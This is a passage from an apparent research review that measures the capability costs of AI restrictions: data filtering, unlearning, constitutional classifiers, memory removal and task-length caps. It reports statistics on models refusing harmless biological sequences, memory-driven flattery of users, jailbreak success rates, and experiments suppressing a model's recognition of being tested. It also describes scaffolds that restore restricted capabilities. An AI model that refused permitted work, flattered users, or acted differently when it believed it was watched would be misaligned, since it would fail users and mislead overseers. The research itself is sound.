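A developer cannot tell how a filter will affect a model without training one on the filtered text. In Chen and colleagues' trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier at separating harmful from harmless test documents. But when they used it as a second check on text that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained with no filter.

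Both teams trained the restricted models on as much text as the unrestricted ones. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues went through the remaining text slightly more than once. This isolates the effect of removing the content. A developer that has already used all the good text it can find would also have less text to train on after filtering, and neither result includes that effect.

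Filtering individual tokens removes less harmless text than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for the harder problem of separating dangerous biology from the rest. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them. At the largest size, the model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Medical exam scores fell to roughly chance under both methods. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly, but it had no visible effect on other sciences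 or the humanities. Performance depended heavily on the share of tokens removed, which Rathi and Radford varied from 3 to 50 percent, and more aggressive filters lowered it across the board.

Filtering can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Rathi and Radford trained their finished models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blanks learned the distinction well, but the one trained on filtered documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. A knowledge benchmark would not detect this problem, which appears only after the refusal training.

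Tice and colleagues tested an idea related to the 2023 proposal to remove alignment and machine-learning documents. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text as discussion of AI. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without that text chose the misaligned action in 31 percent of multiple-choice scenarios, instead of 45 percent. But adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 percent of the total text, cut the rate to 9 percent without any filtering. The additions lowered average scores across seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 points. A developer that only wants better behaviour may therefore not need the restriction, but adding such text would not achieve the 2023 proposal's aim of keeping a model from learning how developers catch misaligned models.

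### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering requires a decision about every document, and those decisions are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues tested a method that tolerates mistakes. They set aside a few neurons and attention heads (parts that relate one token to another) in every layer. Text labelled as biology changes only the set-aside weights. On text labelled as something else, the method switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with no clear label trains everything. After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero. In a related experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled text in the language the team wanted to remove still changed mainly the set-aside weights.

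The team trained a 254-million-parameter model this way on English Wikipedia. This slowed its learning of general knowledge by 6 percent, a direct estimate of the alignment tax in Leike's unit of extra computing. At any given level of skill in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which has two Anthropic co-authors, gave each restricted subject its own module, a small block of weights beside the main ones. The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch modules on and off to get several versions of the model from one training run. Filtering needs five runs to produce the five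 versions the team compared.

The team measured the cost as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to perform equally well. In a small test on children's stories, where four of 48 topics had modules, the ratio on the remaining topics was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering. When the team set aside a fifth of the text instead, the ratio was about 0.88, so the tax may grow with the amount of text that a developer sets aside. For the 800-million-parameter model, the text on the four subjects equalled only 1 percent of the general text, and general performance was close to that of an ordinary model. The method also coped better than filtering with missing labels. When the team labelled only half of the text, filtered models had a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they should have lacked, compared with 0.60 for the modular model.

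It is less clear that these methods would work for exploit writing. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, but a model that writes exploits draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is suited to precise knowledge found in a few documents but not to general tendencies. By that reasoning, the low costs measured for biology and medicine can't be assumed to hold for cybersecurity.

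### Unlearning and refusal training

Unlearning takes much less compute than another pretraining run because it starts from a finished model. Its main weakness is that further training can undo it. Shilov and colleagues retrained their restricted models on biology until they matched an unrestricted one. This took 92 million tokens for the model with removable weights and 13 million for one that had gone through RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal response to chosen texts. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap with medicine at 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened as models grew.

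The damage to harmless knowledge varies by method. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, had similarly small effects on general skills. They left out another method, TAR, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models produce garbled text and damaged unrelated abilities.

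General tests can miss differences between restriction methods that would matter to a biologist. O'Brien and colleagues wrote questions about dual-use biology and supplied the abstract of a paper that contained each answer. The filtered models could still answer well from the abstract, but the circuit-broken models could not. This is a safety gap in filtering, because an attacker can supply documents too. It also means that a scientist who supplies a paper loses much less to filtering than a closed-book test would suggest.

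Sun and colleagues treat the damage that refusal training does to other skills as a kind of forgetting, in which safety updates also disturb weights that those skills rely on. They use small sets of general tasks to estimate which weight changes would hurt those skills, then remove that component from each safety update. This raised the average gain from safety training from 34.0 to 42.7 percent on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The average mixes safety scores with general ones, so it does not isolate the tax. Still, the result suggests that some of the tax comes from the training technique, and that a developer could avoid that part without loosening the restriction.

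### Classifiers

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers date from early 2025. They are trained on examples that Anthropic generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that they cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they required 23 percent more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent on real traffic, which it says limited the system's usefulness in practice.

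*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's summary, estimates the computing from the number of tokens each classifier would read and write. It assumes for simplicity that the classifiers check whole answers instead of following them as they appear. According to the summary, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. That does not make it negligible, because 0.38 percent of a million requests is 3,800 refusals, even if a smaller sample cannot detect the increase.

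The 2026 version works in two steps. First, a very simple classifier called a probe reads internal activity that the model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for one mid-sized open model the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe then passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. During December 2025 the team ran the system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 percent of them. The system needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the team's copy of the first version. If that copy added the same 23 percent as the original, the new system adds about 0.8 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

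The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent probably overstates the improvement. In the team's side-by-side comparison, the copy of the first version refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, so refusals fell by about a third. An intermediate design refused less than the final one, at 0.036 percent, but used about eight times as much computing. The refusal rate also depends partly on the threshold the team chose. For most of these designs, they set it so that the classifier would flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations. Better engineering therefore shows up mainly as fewer successful attacks at a similar refusal rate. Successful attacks fell by almost three-quarters between the first version and the last.

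**False positives.** The 0.05 percent includes requests that really were dangerous, so the false positive rate must be lower. For specialists it can be far higher. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives the rates at which three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with harmless biological ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 and 7 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins is within the margin of error, yet Sonnet refused harmless sequences almost six times as often. So a large part of the cost to biologists bought little or no extra caution about toxins. (These refusals could come from training as well as from classifiers, and an outside tester cannot easily tell which.)

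Even the better of the two rates would mean refusing many harmless requests, because they are much more common than harmful ones. If one sequence in a thousand were a toxin, Opus 4.8 would refuse about 66 harmless sequences for every toxin it encountered.

**Latency.** A classifier that runs alongside the model can use more computing without delaying the answer, but one that must approve the whole answer first will delay it. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers check the answer as the model writes it, which should keep the wait short for most requests, but their published figures measure added computing rather than delay. Measuring the delay would require timing responses with the classifiers on and off, and looking separately at the 5.5 percent of exchanges that go to the second classifier.

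A company whose contracts forbid Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable traffic cannot use the model, even if none of its requests would trigger a classifier. The company loses all the value the model would have added over its next-best option. Neither the classifier's trigger rate nor a difference in benchmark scores includes this loss. A filter applied before training does not require retaining traffic.

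### The costs side by side

| | Filtered training data | Removable modules | Unlearning | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | One training run per version | One run for all versions, several percent slower in small tests | A short extra stage of training | Training and attack-testing a separate system |
| Cost per request | None | Slight, from extra weights | None | About 1 percent more computing, some delay |
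| Spillover | Neighbouring subjects | Neighbouring subjects | Varies by method | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones |
| How the developer reverses it | Further training | Switches the module on | Returns to the earlier weights | Switches them off |
| How vetted users get an exemption | A second model, or supplied documents | Their module stays on | A second model | Classifiers stay off for them |
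| Removal by someone who has the weights | Hard | About as hard as with filtering | Fairly easy | Immediate |

The last row matters mostly to developers that publish their weights, since anyone can run a published model without its classifiers. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models still resisted learning the forbidden subject after 300 million tokens of training on it. For a company that keeps its weights private, the rows on reversal and exemption probably matter more. If Anthropic had filtered biology out of Fable's training data, loosening the restriction in August would have required teaching the model the missing material.

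Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. They conclude that a developer could restore dual-use material fairly efficiently for trusted users, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even cheaper exemption, in which trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the restricted documents. This would restore facts but is less likely to restore the judgement a model gains from training on a whole field's literature.

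Adapters can also provide exemptions. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the restricted subjects and then trained an adapter for each one, and the results were close to those from filtering. But performance generally fell when they loaded more than one adapter at a time, which did not happen with the modules. With adapters, a customer cleared for both virology and nuclear physics would therefore get a worse model than a customer cleared for only one.

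### Why training-time costs are harder to measure

Developers can turn a classifier off, so they can run the same weights with and without it on the same day. They can also let it flag real requests without blocking them, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Measuring this way takes few resources and doesn't disrupt users.

To measure how a filter affects a model's capabilities, the developer has to train the model again on unfiltered text. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues report for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost $40,000. For a model that needs a thousand times as much computing, the cost would be $40 million. The unfiltered model would have little commercial use unless the developer planned to sell it to vetted customers, and no frontier developer is known to have paid for such a pair purely to measure the alignment tax.

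One pair would not settle the question either, because two training runs on identical data give slightly different models. Roland and colleagues did three runs at each size below two billion parameters but only one at two and five billion. At five billion, their modular model did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to an interaction between model size and the training settings, which may be right, but chance is hard to rule out with a single run.

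Removable modules would solve part of this problem. A developer could test the model with the cybersecurity module on and then off, and measure the difference in benchmark scores as easily as Anthropic can with Fable and Mythos. But training this way slows learning equally in both versions, so the developer would still need an ordinary training run to measure the slowdown.

### Extrapolating from small models

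Most of the evidence on training-time restrictions therefore comes from models far smaller than those sold commercially. The trends among these smaller models are favourable. Roland and colleagues found that, between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, larger filtered models fell further behind on the removed subjects, while the loss on everything else stayed small. Rathi and Radford warn that the gap on removed subjects could start to shrink in larger models, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter or from documents it finds during use. A developer would then have to filter more aggressively to get the same protection, which would do more damage to the model's other abilities.

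A bigger difficulty is that small models have few advanced abilities for filtering to damage. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing on dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on models below 1.8 billion parameters and found even the unfiltered ones too weak for a useful comparison. O'Brien and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions to test models that had not been trained to follow instructions. None of these models could have designed a protein or debugged a large program, so the experiments can't show whether filtering damages that kind of work. The finding of no loss covers textbook knowledge and simple reasoning, but most of a frontier model's commercially valuable abilities go beyond those.

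Theory gives some reason to expect the tax on unrelated skills to shrink. In Young's geometric account, the tax rate for training that shifts a model's internal states is approximately

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with the safety direction only by accident, because the model has to pack many features into limited space. With 100 such capabilities, the second term is 0.1 at 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 at 10,000. The first term, τ₀, comes from real connections in the data, such as those between vaccine research and pathogen research, and does not shrink. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the second term doesn't shrink either. Young proposes a test, which is to plot the tax on each task against model size and see which ones level off. For capability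 restrictions, the tasks that level off are likely to be the ones closest to the forbidden subject, so an average over all tasks could fall while biologists gained nothing.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, approaches extrapolation through measurement, and fixed the analysis in advance so that the results could not influence the method. For each risk r, Canale models the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety as

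B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

where N is the size or capability of the model. If α_r is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In public data on small classifiers trained to resist attacks, the exponent was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive computing. In a pilot on Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to classify.

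Canale also proves that when the total effort is a sum of several such terms, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, but it may be almost invisible in small models. Extrapolating from small models can therefore underestimate the total. In an invented example, the total is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.2. At N = 1 the total is 101 and appears to grow with an exponent of 0.51. Extending that trend to a model 1,000 times larger predicts about 3,350, while the true total is about 7,140. At a million times larger, the prediction is too low by a factor of more than 140. In the pilot, the local exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, as expected if a faster-growing term is starting to dominate.

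These experiments measure effort, so they do not directly measure the performance lost to a capability restriction. Canale's framework also includes that loss as a measure of the burden, provided the tester holds the level of safety constant, which small-model filtering studies rarely do. If a filter leaves two-thirds of the dangerous knowledge in one model and almost none in another, the models are under different restrictions, and comparing their performance losses across sizes mixes the effect of scale with the effect of strictness. A better design would be to set a target level for the dangerous skill, adjust the filter at each size until the model meets it, and record the loss on a harmless skill that even the smallest model has. The researchers could then publish a prediction of the loss at the next size up before training that model.

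## Trials of assistants with and without persistent memory

The loss from switching off persistent memory is hard to measure by running the same assistant with and without it, because assistants retain information in several ways. Most published comparisons remove only one or two of them.

### How assistants remember

The simplest memory is a list of facts about the user, such as that they are vegetarian. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that pick out such facts after each turn or at the end of a session, then paste the whole list into the prompt of every later conversation, relevant or not. Other assistants search past chats and add only the passages that best match the new request. An assistant may also have files where the model writes notes for itself, which it can open and edit like any other file.

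Memory can hold procedures as well as facts. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes software that reviews an agent's finished tasks, extracts the steps and checks that worked, and adds them to the prompt when a similar task comes up.

"Memory off" can therefore mean several restrictions. Hiding a user's saved facts may still let the assistant search past chats. Deleting a coding agent's notes leaves the project's comments and documentation, which contain much of the same information. A developer could also stop an assistant from saving anything new while letting it read what it already has. Long-standing users would lose little at first, but more as the old memories went out of date. These restrictions also protect against different risks. Herd's concern that a model may drift as it picks up new beliefs applies more to notes the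 model writes for itself than to a list of dietary preferences.

### Benchmarks with a no-memory arm

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related tasks, each in a fresh session. An early task might state a rule, teach a workflow or correct an old fact, and a later task would depend on it without repeating it. The study ran the later tasks twice, with and without access to whatever the agent had saved, keeping the model, prompt, tools and grader the same. The benchmark has 26 sequences and 204 tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

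| Model | Memory off | Memory on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Memory helped most with recalling a fact (gains of 0.23 to 0.37) and applying a correction (0.12 to 0.36). It helped less with repeating a workflow, and least with looking up stored information at the right moment (0.05 to 0.11). Some gains differ from the subtraction by 0.01 because of rounding. Agents often fail to consult memories they have. Anthropic's June system card lists a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

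Every later task in PAST-Bench needs something from an earlier session or a stored reference. The gains therefore estimate v_t, the value lost when the restriction takes effect, but do not show how often such tasks come up in real work.

The gain from memory also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and stored notes. With MiniMax-M2.7 held fixed, memory raised scores by 0.12 to 0.15 in four scaffolds and lowered them by 0.08 in a fifth, Agent-Zero. One experiment shows how a scaffold can exaggerate the loss from removing memory. Xue and colleagues added a rule to the Hermes scaffold that made the agent consult its memory before answering certain questions. The score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38, so the gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.17. An agent built to rely on memory does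 badly without it, so a fair estimate of how much the restriction lowers performance needs a no-memory arm designed to work without memory.

Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* presents 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, in which an agent looks up records, checks policies and changes a database while talking to a simulated customer. Testers run each task five times and record how often the agent succeeds, whether it succeeds all five times, what the run costs, and how good the customer's experience was, including how much effort it took. Without memory, GPT-5.1 succeeded all five times on about 30 percent of the travel tasks.

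Microsoft later reported "about a 5%" improvement with procedural memory on this benchmark and another called Tau-Bench. It did not say whether this meant percentage points or a relative gain, and it gave no figures for cost or customer effort. If it meant five points on the five-run measure, the gain in the success rate per run could be smaller. If all travel tasks were equally hard, passing 30 percent of them five times in a row would require a success rate of 78.6 percent per run, since 0.786⁵ ≈ 0.30. Raising the five-run figure to 35 percent would require 81.1 percent per run, an increase of only 2.5 points. For a business that needs the agent to be right every time, the five-point gain may be more relevant.

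Pallet (2026), which sells a memory layer, found a far larger effect on 44 tasks that depend on a customer's own history, such as deciding which of 14 queues an email belongs in. Average accuracy across seven models rose from 22 to 62 percent. By contrast, Patronus AI's *Introducing MEMTRACK* reports no significant improvement from giving agents either of two commercial memory tools, Mem0 and Zep.

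The choice of tasks probably explains much of this spread. No model, however capable, can deduce a company's private routing rules. *WritePolicyBench* (El Cham, 2026) is an extreme case because it scores which events a memory retains, so a system with no memory scores zero by definition. The benchmark can compare ways of storing information, but it can't measure how much performance suffers when that information is withheld. It also shows that more storage isn't always better, since one method's score fell from 0.51 to 0.16 when its storage grew tenfold and it kept too much irrelevant information.

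### Whether the loss grows with capability

In Slay the Spire, notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8. If that pattern holds generally, a developer that measured a small loss from restricting memory in one generation of models could not assume the loss would be small in the next.

The result is hard to convert into an estimate of the alignment tax, because Anthropic gives no scores. Notes added three times as many points for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, but that could mean three points against one or thirty against ten. A stronger model might gain more because it writes better notes or uses them better, and either advantage should carry over to other long tasks. But Opus 4.8, which reached the final act a third as often as Fable 5, may also have played too badly for notes to matter. Good notes change little in a game that a model nearly always loses or nearly always wins, so the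 gain from memory could rise with capability for a while and then fall.

PAST-Bench partly supports the idea that the alignment tax of withholding memory rises with model capability. The seven models score about the same without memory, as expected when the missing information can't be worked out, and their scores differ more with memory. GPT-5.4 has the highest score with memory and the largest gain, while MiniMax-M2.7 has the lowest score and the smallest gain. However, Claude Opus 4.6 gained no more than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and MiniMax's gain varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the order of the models in the middle is not very reliable.

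In Pallet's test, software outside the model retrieved the memories and put them in the prompt, and all seven models gained between 36 and 45 points. Capability may matter more when the model itself has to decide what to write down and when to look it up, as Fable did in the game.

Memory that spans months still works badly. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports that the best systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 when asked to remember information over three months. On questions that required several steps of reasoning about memories that had changed, every system except Fable 5 scored zero. Withholding this kind of memory therefore sacrifices little capability today, but Fable 5's result suggests the loss could grow quickly.

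### When memory makes answers worse

PersistBench measures two kinds of harm. In the first, a fact from one part of a user's life leaks into an unrelated answer, such as when a detail about their schooling affects a reply to a medical question. In the second, a stored belief or trait leads the model to flatter the user instead of answering objectively. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 examples of each, plus 100 requests where a stored fact should help. The median model failed on 53 percent of the leakage examples and nearly 98 percent of the flattery examples. It failed to make full use of helpful memories in 16.5 percent of cases.

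These rates are much higher than a user would encounter, because the team searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and counted an example as failed if any of three answers was bad. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked irrelevant facts in 6.5 percent of examples on a single attempt and 18 percent over three. Inspect Evals' *PersistBench*, a public implementation of the test, reproduced the original rates reasonably well for two open models, with flattery rates within three percentage points and leakage rates within eight.

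Two controls suggest that the memories cause most of the failures. With memory disabled, five models flattered the user in about 30 percent of the flattery examples, far less often than with memory enabled. Some of that 30 percent may be chance agreement that the AI judge counted as flattery, because the judge had access to the stored beliefs even when the model did not. In a subset of the examples, the team replaced the user's memories with another user's, and flattery rates fell from mostly above 80 percent to between 6 and 42 percent.

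*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on memories that are true and relevant but misleading. In one example, a user has angrily criticised the assistant for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. When later asked about an otherwise healthy child with a severe allergic reaction, the assistant withholds epinephrine, which is the correct treatment. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2 percent without memory and at most 71.2 percent with any of five memory methods. A Qwen model scored 81.8 percent without memory and at most 71.0 percent with it.

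Every question in MemTrapBench can be answered without memory, so memory can do almost nothing to improve scores. When the researchers removed the traps but kept the history, scores on two subsets were close to or slightly above the no-memory score. Adding written advice about such traps to the prompt raised one method's score on Gemini by 14.9 points, to about 85 percent, nearly the score without memory. Most of that method's loss was therefore avoidable without turning memory off.

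These harms complicate the earlier formula for a restriction's alignment tax. Disabling memory hurts users on tasks that build on earlier sessions, but v_t is negative for unrelated tasks where a stored fact would have made the answer worse. Memory is therefore an exception to the rule that disabling a feature can hardly improve on the unrestricted model.

In another experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues showed the assistant only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold, then raised the threshold until it saw almost none. Leakage fell from 50 percent to zero and flattery from 88 to 14 percent, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Hiding the memories therefore prevented 74 failures per hundred flattery-prone questions and added 77 per hundred questions that needed memory. If a user asked equal numbers of both, and the three kinds of failure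 were equally bad, these effects would nearly cancel, and any leakage avoided would make hiding the memories a net benefit. Real requests are less hazardous than these examples, so this overstates the harm. But disabling memory could plausibly help someone who mostly wants impartial answers to self-contained questions, and greatly hinder someone who returns to the same project every day.

### Studies of users

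Users often want assistants to remember more. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, one group's chatbot could use data from a wearable ring and the other's could not, but people in both groups wanted it to remember more of their conversations. However, randomised trials have found that memory has little effect on how users rate an assistant.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to versions of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

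*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. Participants whose chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions noticed that it knew more about them, but their ratings of its usefulness and competence rose no faster than those of participants whose chatbot had no memory. About 10 percent of participants dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups.

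After the first session in this trial, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the personalisation instructions, which only the models in the personalised groups received. A trial that changes both the memory and the instructions can't separate their effects.

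Both trials used conversations in which it matters little if the assistant forgets earlier sessions. Nobody had to explain a codebase or a client's requirements again each morning. Akbulut and colleagues also designed their trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which 40 people used an AI diary companion for four months. The software randomly assigned each of 1,872 sessions to one of seven levels of memory, from a summary of earlier conversations to that summary plus the whole history. Accuracy on direct questions about the past rose from 19.7 to 70.1 percent, but average satisfaction stayed within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only level. The full history also used 22 times as many input tokens as the summary and slowed replies from 1.9 to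 3.3 seconds. Since every session included the summary, the trial measures the value of additional memory but not what people would lose without any.

The same data help explain why people ask for a feature that barely affects their ratings. Only 1.4 percent of users' messages involved memory in a way the researchers could detect. When a user referred to something from the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher if the companion's reply showed that it remembered. Users made such references in 48 of the 1,270 sessions with usable ratings. Even if memory caused the whole difference, a companion that remembered in all 48 sessions would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.56 × 48/1,270) compared with one that remembered in none.

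The companion often failed at those moments even when it had the information. With the full history, it answered 78.8 percent of direct questions about the relevant facts but mentioned only 7.9 percent of those facts in its natural replies. A better assistant might therefore benefit more from the same memory.

There is little evidence on how much time users spend repeating context. Sumida and colleagues found 62 messages in which users restated something they had said before, or about one in every 30 sessions. The rate would presumably be higher without the summary. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that users of a companion with memory shortened their opening messages by 3.4 percent a day, which compounds to about a third over two weeks, and rated its help slightly higher in the second week. These changes over time may not be due to memory, since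 Akbulut and colleagues saw perceived usefulness rise daily even when the chatbot had none.

No major developer appears to publish the share of users who turn memory off. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because people may opt out for privacy and accept a less useful assistant. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT's memory in which most users found that what it had kept did not match their expectations, and some of them might be glad to lose the feature.

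### The missing withdrawal trial

None of these studies randomly removed all the assistant memories people had built up over months of ordinary use, and no published trial of a commercial assistant appears to have done so. Sumida and colleagues came closest, but they always left the summary in place.

Such a trial would need two separate populations, new users and established users. The developer would give memory to a random group of new users and withhold it from the rest, then follow both groups for at least three or four months, because a memory with only a week's content is of little use. Among established users, it would hide the stored memories of a random group and leave the others' in place. The comparison among new users estimates what people forgo when an assistant never had memory, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to launch without it. The comparison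 among established users also includes the disruption of losing something they had organised their work around, so it is the relevant one for deciding whether to remove memory, though the disruption may fade as users adapt.

Researchers should also switch saved facts, chat search and the model's own files on and off separately. If the files account for most of the safety risk and the saved facts for most of the value, a developer could withhold the files and keep the saved facts. The instructions should be as similar as possible in every group, but each version of the assistant should still be designed to work well with the memory it has.

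A trial that relied on satisfaction scores alone would need a very large sample. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of δ standard deviations takes about 16/δ² people per group. For δ = 0.02, that is 40,000 people per group, which is feasible for a large developer but for almost no one else.

*Causal Memory Policy* points to a way of reducing this number. Researchers can't see what answer an unretrieved memory would have led to, so they have to vary retrieval deliberately. In the group without memory, the system could keep saving and searching memories in the background, and record when it would have used one without showing it to the model. Researchers could then compare only those sessions with the matching sessions in the group with memory. If the effect in these sessions were close to 0.56 standard deviations, about 50 of them per group would be enough to detect it, or somewhat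 more if some people contribute several sessions. Background saving also keeps the memories intact, so the developer could restore them afterwards. The developer would still need to sample the remaining sessions for leaks and flattery, and to count the words users use to repeat themselves.

### Caps on task length and limits on self-knowledge

The nearest evidence for the effect of a cap on unattended work is a curve of a model's score against the time or tokens it may use. The loss on an affected task is the score at the length the model would have chosen minus the score at the cap. If scores rise by five points with each doubling of time, cutting an eight-day run to one day removes three doublings and lowers the score by 15 points. If 2 percent of runs would have lasted eight days, the average loss over all runs is 0.3 points, although the users who start those runs may be the ones who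 pay the most.

Published results suggest the curve is steep for some tasks and flat for others. Anthropic states that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, and describes a genomics project on which Mythos 5 worked largely autonomously for more than a week. By contrast, Fable 5 migrated Stripe's 50-million-line codebase in one day, which would just fit under a one-day cap. On Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at the "high" effort setting rather than the maximum, so a limit on effort there could leave performance unchanged.

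Cutting off the records of old runs at one day would overestimate how much a one-day cap reduces performance, because a model told its limit in advance can plan for it. The cap also reduces performance more when memory is banned. A model that keeps notes can resume an eight-day project each morning after a person has reviewed the work, whereas one without notes has to reconstruct its plan from the unfinished work.

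Evidence on limiting a model's self-knowledge is thinner still. Anthropic's June system card includes experiments that suppress Mythos 5's internal signs of recognising a test, and others that steer it away from thinking about how its work will be graded, which changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The first set checks whether safety results can be trusted, and neither set quantifies the loss of usefulness. Tice and colleagues came closer to the restriction itself by training small models without text about AI, but those models were too weak for long projects, where knowing one's own tools and limits should matter most.

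A direct test would withhold one piece of information at a time, such as the model's name, which tools it has or how much time remains, and compare results on long tasks. The name probably matters little for most work. Withholding the time remaining would matter more, because a model can't plan around a time limit without that information, so the limit would reduce performance further.

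## Outside tools that give back a withheld capability

If an assistant forgets everything overnight, its user can keep notes and paste them in the next morning, and many companies have software that does this. An outside aid like this, called a scaffold, can supply part of what a restricted model or product lacks. The value it restores, minus the cost of running it, counts towards R, the recovery term in the formula for a restriction's alignment tax.

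### How a scaffold fills the gap

An external memory store does the same job as built-in memory using separate software. A program saves facts from each conversation in a database, then searches it and pastes the best matches into later prompts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this turns memory into a search problem. The wrong records distract the model, and if the search misses the right ones, the model responds as if they had never been saved. Document retrieval works the same way, with manuals or research papers in the database.

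An outside program can work around a cap on session length by running the model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a plan, lets it work until the limit, saves its files and a list of what remains, and opens a fresh session with that list. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a related loop for inputs too long for a model to read. The program keeps the input outside the model and shows the model only basic details, such as the input's length and opening words. The model then writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call and combines the answers.

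A model that lacks information about itself can read it in the prompt. The prompt might give the model's name, tools, past results on similar work and time remaining.

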